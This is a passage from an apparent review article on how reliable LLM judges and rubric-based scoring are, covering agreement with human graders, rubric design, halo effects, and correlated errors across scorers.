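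Shi and colleagues also report high agreement among the annotators, with a Gwet's AC1 (an alternative to kappa) of 0.95. The value is high mostly because the annotators rarely objected. All five endorsed the verdicts on 225 of the 254 criteria, and the 32 objections were spread over the other 29, so annotators hardly ever objected to the same verdict. If each had objected at random at the same overall rate, all five would have endorsed about 88% of the verdicts, almost exactly the 88.6% observed. The objections may have been careless, or each annotator may have caught errors that the others missed. Independent grades would have helped to tell which.

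In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, annotators re-graded 290 decisions by the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, without seeing its verdicts. They reached a consensus on 278, and the judge matched 250 of those, or 89.9% (kappa 0.75). The annotators agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. On safety criteria, they agreed with 10 of its 17 fails. These figures exclude the 12 decisions without a consensus, which were probably among the hardest.

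The two studies used different texts, criteria and judges, so the gap between 97.5% and 89.9% does not measure the effect of showing people the judge's verdict. To measure that effect, researchers would need to randomly assign annotators to grade the same items with or without the verdict.

### Agreement between human graders

A judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. If two physicians often disagree about whether a reply "explains the risks clearly", a scorer will often disagree with at least one of them. *LiveMedBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, therefore uses the macro-F1 between two physicians to measure grading difficulty. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models for undesirable behaviour, the judge agreed with six annotators 86.7% of the time. The kappa between the judge and the annotators was 0.71, within 0.05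 of the kappa between the annotators themselves.

Matching the human figure is still a weaker result than it sounds. Let a be the share of yes/no criteria on which two graders agree, and let q be the share of those on which the scorer agrees with them. When the graders disagree, the scorer must match exactly one of them. Its average agreement with an individual grader is

agreement = a × q + (1 − a) / 2

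The two physicians in Hisada and colleagues' study agreed on 75.6% of criteria. A scorer that matched every verdict they shared would agree with an individual physician 87.8% of the time, on average. Another scorer could contradict both physicians on 16% of the criteria on which they agreed and still appear as good as a physician, because its average agreement with them would also be about 75.6%.

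A scorer's measured agreement can exceed the agreement between people. Suppose that each criterion has a correct answer and that two physicians are each right 86% of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). A scorer that is right 80% of the time agrees with the correct answers more often than the physicians agree with each other, even though it is less accurate than either. This can happen whenever a study compares the scorer with a cleaned-up label but compares people with each other's raw labels.

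Hisada and colleagues report that all nine of their LLM graders exceeded the agreement between physicians. Their appendix also compares each physician with the final labels:

| Comparison | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| First physician with second physician | 0.756 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol with final labels | 0.795 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with final labels | 0.851 |
| First physician with final labels | 0.858 |
| Second physician with final labels | 0.898 |

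Both physicians scored higher than the best LLM grader against the same labels, but the comparison favours them because the final labels were based on their verdicts. The physicians also graded the responses while reviewing the rubric, so some of their disagreements may reflect wording that later changed.

A fairer method is to leave each person out in turn. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics graded 159 responses without seeing one another's verdicts or the scorer's. The study compared each physician with a reference based on the other two, so no physician's verdicts could raise their own score. A fourth physician decided the criteria on which the other two disagreed. The study's standard for the scorer was more lenient. One way to pass was for the 95% confidence interval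 of the scorer's macro-F1 to include the physicians' mean, which is easier with a small sample because the interval is wider.

On rating scales, a scorer can also agree more closely with a human consensus than people agree with each other. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests AI agents on financial tasks, reports agreement of 0.720 between its judge and the human consensus on the quality of final answers, compared with 0.567 between people. The consensus removes some of the individual raters' errors. The paper is inconsistent about which statistic the 0.567 figure is, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

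### When more than one verdict is defensible

Human graders may disagree because one of them missed something, and rechecking the evidence can resolve this. They may also disagree because the criterion allows more than one reasonable answer, in which case the final label counts a defensible answer as wrong.

A majority label doesn't show how closely the graders agreed. If five graders vote 5–0 that one reply is "empathetic" and 3–2 that another is, both get the label "met". A scorer that answers "not met" is penalized equally for both, although two of the five graders agree with it on the second. The majority can also be wrong when the minority knows more, for example if one cardiologist among three physicians spots a dangerous omission that the other two miss.

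In *The Culture Within* (2026), annotators judged whether models' responses followed a documented cultural norm, without seeing the verdicts of the two LLM judges. The judges agreed with 86% and 87% of the individual human labels, and each agreed with 18 of the 20 majority labels (90%). With only 20 majority labels, the increase could easily be due to chance. In about 86% of the disagreements, the judge was stricter than the annotator.

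More detailed criteria may not resolve such disagreements. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify the annotation guidelines of three benchmarks without access to the human labels. The five LLM judges then agreed more with each other, but not more with human graders. When a model clarifies an ambiguous guideline, it can settle on a different interpretation from the one human graders used.

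Researchers can keep the individual votes and report agreement separately for unanimous and divided items. Errors on unanimous items are more serious. If the scorer gives probabilities, they can also compare the probability of "met" with the share of graders who chose it. A probability of 0.6 fits a 3–2 vote for "met" much better than a 5–0 vote. Five votes give only a rough estimate of how a larger group would divide, so this comparison needs many items.

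Another option is to have graders list every level they would accept before showing them the scorer's result. Suppose a grader would choose 4 for helpfulness but would also accept 3. Scores of 3 and 5 are both one level from the grader's choice, but only 3 is acceptable. Because graders answer first, the scorer's reasoning can't influence them. However, two scorers can both stay within the acceptable range and still rank texts differently.

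### Errors in the rubric

A scorer that agrees with human graders applies the criteria as people do, but the criteria themselves may be wrong. Hisada and colleagues traced more than a third of the problems they corrected to HealthBench's original rubrics. One rubric gave 7 points for suggesting that a patient with postpartum depression might split or skip doses of an antidepressant, but deducted 10 for recommending such changes without consulting a psychiatrist. Another deducted 8 points for useful first-aid instructions. A third was left unfinished, penalising a reply that "Uses heavily technical terms like".

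Other criteria were correct in only some countries. For a conversation about chest pain, the original rubric required the reply to give Brazilian emergency numbers. When Hisada and colleagues translated the conversation and rubric into Japanese without adapting them, none of 54 replies met that criterion. After they changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of the same replies met it. The score of one reply from Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.84 under the adapted rubric.

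These errors barely affected the overall results. In conversations that were the same in both versions, the scorer's verdicts changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria and on 7.3% of unchanged criteria when it regraded them. Across the whole benchmark, the average score of 18 models rose by 0.03, and their ranking stayed largely the same.

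## Does dividing quality into many criteria make scores better?

An analytic rubric replaces one overall grade with several narrower questions, which leave less room for interpretation. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a method for scoring text with yes/no checklists, gives the example of asking whether all words are spelled correctly instead of how well a sentence follows the rules of grammar. If a reply meets 15 of 20 criteria, a reader can also look up the five it failed. *AutoChecklist* (2026), which describes software for writing and applying checklists, adds that yes/no answers avoid the subjectivity of numerical scales.

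There is a statistical argument as well. If a scorer's errors on different criteria are independent, they partly cancel out in the average. If the errors on any two criteria have a correlation of r, averaging k criteria reduces the error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Twenty criteria count as twenty independent ones when r = 0, but as only about three when r = 0.3. At r = 0.3, even an unlimited number of criteria would count as only 3.3. A long rubric therefore helps most when the scorer makes different mistakes on different criteria.

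Dividing quality into many criteria also causes problems. According to Chen and colleagues, a list of criteria lets judges ignore anything not on it, and each added criterion can interfere with the others. Adding up the points also treats the criteria as independent, even though some make sense only if others are met. For example, a medical reply that recommends the wrong drug could still earn points for stating that drug's dose correctly.

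### Experiments on dividing the rubric

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study by some of the RAND researchers who built the Judge Reliability Harness, compared scoring with whole and divided rubrics. The researchers first put the whole rubric in one prompt and asked for one score. They then had a language model split the rubric into weighted subcriteria for two benchmarks. For two others, whose rubrics list the items a response must contain, the scorer checked each item in a separate request and a program added up the results.

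The table shows the average distance from the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale. Each figure is the mean for five models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Benchmark | Division | Error, whole rubric | Error, divided | Models that did worse with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE (school essays) | 6 subcriteria | 12.9% | 15.6% | 5 of 5 |
| HarmBench (harmful replies) | 9 subcriteria | 11.9% | 25.7% | 5 of 5 |
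| BioTAQ (biology answers) | 1 to 22 items | 16.8% | 14.6% | 2 of 5 |
| TwistDNA (agents ordering DNA) | List of items | 5.8% | 9.2% | 5 of 5 |

Subcriteria increased the error for every model on both benchmarks. Checking items separately reduced the error for the three smaller models on BioTAQ, with the largest drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 26.3% to 15.5%. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models handle several criteria in one prompt poorly. But BioTAQ has only 48 answers, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

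Dev and colleagues recommend the whole-rubric prompt as the default and report that it reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That figure compares the five models with weaker ones, Prometheus 13B and GPT-4.1 nano. The weaker models also received the whole rubric in one prompt, so the figure does not measure the benefit of keeping the rubric whole.

The experiment also tested one particular way of dividing a rubric, in which an algorithm chose the weights of the subcriteria using 85 synthetic examples. Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights fitted those examples too closely. HarmBench may also be poorly suited to division. Its score is the number of people, out of three, who judged that a reply carried out a harmful request. If a reply plainly does so but meets only some of nine subcriteria, a weighted average puts it in the middle of the scale.

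Lee and colleagues found that dividing each quality into yes-or-no questions usually raised the scores' correlation with human ratings. People chose the aspects of each quality and wrote the first questions. GPT-4o then added more and removed those that were redundant or off the subject. A text's score was the share of questions that the scorer answered with "yes". The comparison method was G-Eval, in which the scorer rates each quality on a numerical scale. For news summaries, the average rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.40 with G-Eval to 0.48 with the checklists. It rose for all twelve scorers, by amounts ranging from 0.01 for GPT-4 Turbo to 0.27 for Mistral-Small. For chatbot replies, it rose for ten of the twelve. The checklists also increased the average agreement between scorers by 0.45.

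The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because Dev and colleagues measured how far scores were from the experts' scores, and Lee and colleagues measured how closely they matched the experts' ranking. Suppose experts give four replies 1, 2, 4 and 5 out of 5. A checklist gives them 3.4, 3.6, 4.0 and 4.2, and a single overall grade gives them 2, 1, 5 and 4. The checklist ranks the replies in the same order as the experts, so its rank correlation is 1, compared with 0.6 for the single grade. But it does worse on Dev and colleagues' measure, with an average error of 1.2 points compared with 1.0.

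Some of the checklists' advantage may also come from their finer scale. A scorer that returns a whole number from 1 to 5 gives many texts the same score, while the share of "yes" answers to twenty questions can take 21 values. Averaging the five levels of a single question, weighted by the probability the scorer assigns to each, would also break many of these ties without dividing quality into criteria.

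### Fixed checklists, quoted evidence and recalibration

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tested how much of the difference between methods comes from the scale. Their method, RULERS, has three stages. First, a language model turns the rubric into a checklist, which stays the same for every text. Next, the judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the text, and a program checks that evidence where it can. Finally, a statistical model trained on 200 human-scored texts converts the results to the human scale.

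Hong and colleagues also recalibrated a single overall grade and a CheckEval checklist with the same 200 texts. The table shows agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

| Texts | Single grade | Checklist | Single grade, recalibrated | Checklist, recalibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
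| English learners' essays | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Descriptions of data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

After recalibration, the single grade and the checklist differed by at most about 0.02. On the learners' essays, where the checklist had looked much worse, most of the gap came from the checklist's scale. Without recalibration, the checklist beat the single grade in 9 of 16 combinations of judge and dataset, so dividing the rubric was not reliably better or worse.

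RULERS did much better on both sets of essays, but its lead on the other two sets was within the margin of error. It also had an advantage in recalibration, because its statistical model received a separate score for each trait, such as organisation or language, along with other signals, and could learn from the human scores how to combine them, while the model for the other methods received only the final score. Dividing quality into criteria may therefore help mainly by giving the statistical model more information. This explanation is consistent with the large gains Šuppa and Kopčan got from fitting a simple model to Jev's answers on student essays.

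Hong and colleagues removed the fixed checklist and the cited evidence from RULERS in turn, which lowered kappa by 0.02 to 0.07. These drops are small enough to be due to chance. Every version kept the trained model, so the experiment does not show how well RULERS would do without human-scored texts. Cited evidence still helps a person check a verdict. A program can catch an invented quotation, but a misreading of a real one is much harder to catch.

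### Judging criteria one at a time

Dividing a rubric into criteria raises the question of whether the scorer should see them all together or one at a time. Lee and colleagues put several questions in each prompt because a pilot found no noticeable difference between doing this and asking them one at a time.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports a larger comparison, which tested three 2026 models on about 5,000 text-criterion pairs from nine datasets. Each model judged each criterion in a separate request, then judged each text's whole rubric in one request. The last column shows how many verdicts changed when the model repeated the whole-rubric request on a tenth of the texts.

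| Judge | Accuracy with whole rubric, compared with separate requests | Verdicts that differed between the two | Verdicts that changed on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 points | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 points | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 points | 22.6% | 12.1% |

Showing the models the whole rubric changed more verdicts than a rerun did, but made little difference to accuracy. The accuracy gains for Luna and Gemini came from one dataset of English learners' essays, where each was about six points more accurate. On the other eight datasets combined, none of the three models showed a clear difference. Researchers should still keep the method fixed when they compare generators, because many individual verdicts depend on it.

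### The halo effect

One reason to ask about each criterion separately is the halo effect, in which a general impression influences every specific judgement. A grader who likes a reply's confident tone may also overrate its accuracy and completeness. The psychologist Edward Thorndike documented the effect in human ratings in 1920.

Criterion scores can correlate strongly without a halo effect, because good writers tend to do several things well. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove the effects of essay quality and each judge's strictness, then measured the correlation between what remained of the criterion scores. This correlation averaged 0.26 across twelve LLM judges and the five criteria for the Brazilian essays, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49. When six of the cheaper judges scored each criterion in a separate request, their median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

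Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether language models show more of a halo than people do, because the measure depends heavily on the analysis. A first comparison suggested that they might, but it used different essays and criteria for the two groups. A second comparison used the same criteria for both groups on two sets of English essays. The medians for the model judges were 0.19 and 0.37, while the trained human raters ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. However, the same raters had values between 0 and 0.26 when the statistical model included only people.

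Halos in human labels can also hide the benefit of separate requests. In the Brazilian essays, the human scores had a halo of 0.48, higher than eleven of the twelve judges had. If a judge separates the criteria better than the human graders did, its scores may agree less with theirs. This could help explain why separate requests reduce the halo without improving measured accuracy, although no one has tested both on the same texts.

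### Campbell and Fiske's test

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether scores with different names measure different things. A researcher measures several qualities by several methods and calculates the correlations between all the scores. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics study that describes the test, gives conditions that include these:

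- Scores for the same quality by different methods have a correlation clearly above zero.
- This correlation is higher than those between different qualities measured by different methods.
- It is also higher than those between different qualities measured by the same method.

Here is an invented example in which human graders and an LLM judge both score replies for accuracy and clarity.

| | Human accuracy | Human clarity | Judge accuracy | Judge clarity |
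|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy | 1 | | | |
| Human clarity | 0.30 | 1 | | |
| Judge accuracy | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1 | |
| Judge clarity | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1 |

The judge's scores have a correlation of 0.50 with the human grades for both accuracy and clarity, which meets the first condition. The second condition is met only narrowly, because the judge's scores for each quality have a correlation of 0.45 with the human grades for the other. The third is not met, because the judge's accuracy and clarity scores have a correlation of 0.85 with each other. The judge's accuracy score therefore predicts its own clarity score better than it predicts the human grade for accuracy. A study that reported only the two correlations of 0.50 would not show this.

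The same table shows what the judge's scores are good for. If all four scores have the same spread, the judge's total for the two qualities has a correlation of 0.61 with the human total. For the gap between a reply's accuracy and clarity scores, the correlation is much lower:

(0.50 + 0.50 − 0.45 − 0.45) / √((2 − 2 × 0.85) × (2 − 2 × 0.30)) = 0.15

The judge identifies which replies are better overall moderately well, but it does poorly at telling whether a particular reply is more accurate than clear. Its scores would therefore give a developer little help in deciding which quality to work on.

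*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the test to language models playing users with set personalities. It measured six traits by three methods, one of which involved an LLM judge. In 360 tests on one dataset, the first condition held in 99%, the second in 79%, the third in 71%, and all three in 68%. Failures were concentrated in certain traits. On two other datasets, respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were the hardest to tell apart from other traits. So only some of a rubric's criteria may measure separate things.

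### Criteria that collapse into one factor

The criteria in general chatbot benchmarks can overlap much more. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), Feuer, Tseng and colleagues had four models compare answers to Arena-Hard Auto questions on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and give an overall verdict. Most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) had earlier analysed 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgements on the same benchmark and found that correctness, completeness and style all mainly reflected a single factor.

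A halo effect is only one possible explanation for the correlations. Better chatbots may really be more correct, more complete and better written, and finding out how much of the overlap comes from the judge would require a second method of measurement. Judging the criteria together was at most part of the cause. When Feuer and colleagues had the judges score one criterion at a time, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same.

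The criteria also explained only about 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts, and only 10–13% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it did not reason first. The rest may reflect considerations outside the rubric or random noise. A judge that lists criterion scores next to an overall grade therefore may not have derived the grade from them. A program that calculates the total from the criteria by a fixed rule avoids this problem. All of these judges are old, so the figures may not apply to current models.

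### Rubrics written by models

Dividing a quality into dozens of criteria is laborious, and researchers often give part of this work to a language model. When Dev and colleagues had a model rewrite their rubrics in more detail, the error on PERSUADE hardly changed for most judges, but on HarmBench it rose from 10–15% to 44–52%. Lee and colleagues let people choose the aspects of each quality because models tended to confuse related qualities, such as coherence and fluency.

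In *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote rubrics of five to eight criteria for four datasets and then used the rubrics to score texts. When the models saw only a description of the task, the share of their distinct criteria that matched a criterion in the human rubric was 67–100% for assistant replies, 40–80% for news summaries and 33–100% for biomedical summaries.

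Siro and colleagues had each model score the same texts with and without worked examples in the prompt, and counted how often the two scores matched. The average was about 70% with the models' own rubrics and 71% with human rubrics, and the human rubrics gave the higher figure in 14 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. These figures give little support to their conclusion that models apply their own rubrics more consistently than human ones.

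Agreement across models depended on the task. When all five models scored chatbot conversations with Llama's rubric, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 across criteria. With GPT-4o's rubric, it ranged from 0.40 for creativity to 0.78 for depth. On biomedical summaries, it was below 0.2 for every criterion in both rubrics, including accuracy, so two models could give the same summary very different scores under identical instructions.

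Model-written criteria are probably not the only cause of the disagreement on biomedical summaries. Even with the human rubric, but no worked examples, the rank correlations between the models' scores and human scores were only −0.09 to 0.30 on these summaries, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 on the conversations. Checking whether a summary reports a medical study correctly takes knowledge of the subject, which better criteria do not supply.

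## When several scorers agree, does that show they are right?

Suppose three scorers are each right 90% of the time on a yes/no criterion. If their errors are independent, all three give the same verdict on 73% of texts, and only about one in 730 of those shared verdicts is wrong, so agreement is strong evidence that a verdict is right. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every text and one shared verdict in ten is wrong, so agreement adds nothing to the evidence from a single scorer.

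A decision model returns probabilities without writing anything, while an LLM judge usually reasons first, so the two might make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on 5,003 text-criterion pairs with human labels. In September 2026 they compared Jev with three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), and in October they added Perplexity's Decider. The pairs form nine panels from seven benchmarks. Two panels have only yes/no criteria, and the other seven mostly have criteria with ordered levels. All the scorers received the same criterion texts and no graded examples.

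### Accuracy and cost

The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models and took 5 to 350 times as long. These ratios depended on the models and on whether the LLM judge scored one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once. Jev scored all nine panels for six cents in 29 seconds. Gemini, scoring one criterion at a time, cost $20.59 and took 16 minutes.

Each decision model's accuracy was compared with that of three LLM judges on nine panels, for a total of 27 comparisons. When the judges read one criterion at a time, Jev was significantly ahead in four comparisons and behind in four, while the Decider was ahead in eight and behind in five. When the judges read whole rubrics, Jev was significantly behind in three and the Decider in six. These results don't prove that the decision models are as accurate as the LLM judges. With judges reading one criterion at a time, 11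 of Jev's 27 comparisons were too imprecise to show either a difference or a match to within five points.

### Shared errors

The table shows the average quadratic-weighted kappa on the seven panels with ordered levels. The first two columns of figures cover Jev and the three LLM judges, and the last compares each human rater with the average of the others.

| Texts | Scorers with each other | Scorers with human labels | One rater with the others |
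|---|---|---|---|
| English learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single chatbot turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole chatbot conversations | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies based on a fact | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies based on a persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On all seven panels, the scorers agreed more with one another than with the human labels. This was also true when the Decider replaced Jev. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, reports a similar gap, with an average correlation of about 0.83 between LLM judges and 0.65 between a judge and a human rater. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), the judges' scores correlated at only 0.16–0.33 with the average of three annotators' scores. But the annotators hardly agreed with one another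 on at least one criterion, so their average may be a poor standard.

Noisy labels can make scorers agree with each other more than with the labels, even when the scorers' errors are independent. For example, if two scorers are each right on 90% of yes/no verdicts, the labels are right on 80%, and all errors are independent, the scorers will agree with each other 82% of the time but with the labels only 74% of the time.

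Rao and Callison-Burch therefore took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven panels and looked up the three LLM judges' verdicts on the same pairs. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Some repetition would occur by chance, especially if the scorers have similar offsets. The researchers estimated how much by measuring how often each judge gave that wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and human label. By this estimate, the judges would have repeated 50.3% of the errors if their own errors were independent of Jev's. For the Decider's most confident errors, the LLM judges repeated 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

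Less confident errors overlapped less. Across all of Jev's errors, the LLM judges repeated 58–68% on each panel, compared with an expected 27–54%.

On single chatbot turns, a second scorer's agreement adds little evidence that a verdict is right. Jev gave 306 verdicts with high confidence, and 71 of them (23%) were wrong according to the labels. An LLM judge made about 61 of the same 71 errors on average. Even if it also agreed with all 235 correct verdicts, 61 of the 296 shared verdicts (21%) would be wrong. Keeping only the verdicts on which both scorers agree would therefore lower the error rate by less than three percentage points.

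### A shared offset

On six of the seven panels, Jev and all three LLM judges gave lower scores than the human raters on average. The gap was largest on the English learners' essays, which were scored on a five-level scale. On those essays, Jev averaged 1.25 levels below the human raters, Luna 1.28, DeepSeek 1.16 and Gemini 0.77. The human raters put 36.3% of the verdicts at level 4 or 5, but none of these scorers put more than 4.2% there.

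Much of the inaccuracy on these essays came from the offset. Jev's Choice answers matched the human level only 13.4% of the time, but adding one level to every answer would have raised this to 50.4%. The two trained raters matched each other 51.4% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch found this correction from the human labels, so a researcher without labels would not know to apply it.

The Decider was an exception on these essays. Its Score answers matched the human level 51.0% of the time, almost as often as the raters matched each other. The LLM judges also repeated its confident errors in 16 of 36 verdicts, slightly fewer than the expected 19.5. None of the training data that Perplexity has disclosed explains this result.

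The size of the offset depends partly on how the researchers rounded the labels. Nearly half of the essay labels were averages that fell halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded these up. Rounding them down would remove the offset from the Decider's Choice answers, but Jev and the LLM judges would still score too low.

Scorers can also agree on verdicts that are too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four LLM judges from different companies each rated responses as appropriate more often than the stricter clinician did, by 14 to 32 percentage points. That comparison covers only 50 items.

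### Baselines that do not read the text

A scorer can look accurate because one level is very common. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore built two baselines that don't use the text. The baseline for assistant replies always gave the most common level for each criterion. The baseline for long answers chose a level based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer. The table shows how often each scorer matched the human level exactly.

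| Scorer | Assistant replies | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| Jev, Choice | 48.6% | 68.7% |
| Jev, Score | 44.4% | 69.7% |
| Decider, Choice | 63.1% | 69.5% |
| Decider, Score | 55.3% | 71.7% |
| Luna | 39.2% | 71.6% |
| Gemini | 54.6% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek | 46.8% | 65.0% |

On assistant replies, only the Decider's Choice answers beat the baseline, and that lead was not statistically significant. The Decider's training data also included human labels from the same benchmark. On long answers, no scorer differed significantly from the baseline.

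The scorers did get some information from the texts. On assistant replies, Jev's Choice answers and the LLM judges had kappas of 0.29–0.34, while a baseline that always gives the same level has a kappa of 0. On long answers, their kappas were 0.43–0.51, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. The baselines also had an advantage, because the researchers fitted them to the same labels used for testing. Readers still can't learn much about a scorer from its exact accuracy unless the study also reports what such a baseline achieves.

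### Possible explanations

Some of the shared "errors" may be mistakes in the human labels. Selecting Jev's most confident disagreements with the labels is a good way to find bad labels, and other competent scorers would agree with Jev on those. On the six panels with several raters per text, the raters had disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72 confident errors.

However, noisy labels cannot explain all the errors. Random noise would make some scores too high and others too low, but 99.5% of Jev's errors on the learners' essays were too low. Rao and Callison-Burch also collected 12 confident errors from HealthBench, and the physicians had been unanimous on 11 of them. The LLM judges gave the same answer as Jev in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with an expected 10.

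The human raters may also have followed conventions that the criterion texts did not state. The grammar scale for the essays distinguishes "many", "some" and "minimal" errors. The raters had trained on essays by English learners and knew what was normal for that group. The scorers had only these words and a sentence that described the top level as "native-like facility". On the same criterion for how engaging a reply is, Jev and the LLM judges were 0.73 to 1.03 levels too low on one set of chatbot replies but at most 0.31 too low on another, perhaps because the human raters compared each reply with others in its set.

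The scorers sometimes agreed because they applied the written criterion correctly, and they did so better than the raters. For example, one ChatGPT answer incorrectly stated that an SD card does not need a power supply. Two of the three raters called the answer "entirely accurate", but Jev and the LLM judges called it only partially accurate, and the LLM judges identified the false claim.

The Decider received the same criterion texts, so if missing conventions were the whole explanation, it should have scored the essays too low by a similar amount. Similar training data may also contribute. An OpenAI model closely related to Luna labelled some of the Decider's training examples, and Jev's training data are unknown. A tendency to give few top scores would also fit most of the offsets.

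Rao and Callison-Burch say that their data cannot show which of these explanations is right. They identified the possible conventions after seeing the errors and did not rerun the scorers with the conventions written into the criteria or with graded examples. They suggest doing this with the essays and giving the same texts to untrained human readers. If those readers made the same errors as the scorers, missing conventions would be a more likely cause than training data. The study also covers only two decision models, and the panels with ordered levels contain only English texts of at most 1,114 words.

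### Correlated errors across language models

Two studies from 2025 found that different language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

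Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. This overrated models that were less accurate than the judge and underrated those that were more accurate. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model is right on 60 of those 80 and wrong on the other 40 questions. On the 20 questions that both get wrong, they choose the same option 12 times, so the judge marks 72 of the weaker model's answers as correct. A stronger model is right on the judge's 80 questions and ten more. The judge marks those ten as wrong, but marks six of the remaining ten as correct because both models chose the same wrong option. The stronger model therefore scores 86, which is 14 points above the weaker model, although the true gap is 30.

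*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examined nine judges and 39 models. All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Using a judge from a different company therefore does not guarantee an independent check.

### The effective number of scorers

The earlier formula for averaging criteria also applies to scorers. If n scorers have errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the variance of their average error is

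σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent scorers would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent scorers:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five scorers whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.5 independent scorers, or 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6). A sixth would add only 0.03, and no number of scorers would count as more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

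Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence implies another, and the reference label was the one chosen by the majority of 100 human annotators. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. Yang and colleagues measured r for juries of copies of one model. The table gives some of these results. The effective number for Yang and colleagues' jury was calculated from the correlations they reported.

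| Study | Scorers | n | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | Copies of Qwen3-1.7B | 5 | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |

The three frontier models averaged 92% accuracy, compared with 63% for the small models, but shared more of their errors. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier models in the table together reached 93.3% without any small ones. The effective number measures how much independent information the votes contain, not how accurate they are. It also leaves out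 any offset that the scorers share. On the learners' essays, averaging Jev and the three LLM judges would still give scores about 1.1 levels too low.

Unanimous agreement is some evidence that scorers are right. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, while the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the rest. But if the models' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

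Shared errors can also make a difference between two generators look more certain than it is. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs of responses produce 1,000 votes, but votes on the same pair are not independent. Hossain and colleagues drew many sets of 100 pairs and tested whether one group of responses was better. Treating every vote as independent gave a significant result in 79% of sets, compared with 52% when each pair counted as one observation.

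### Juries

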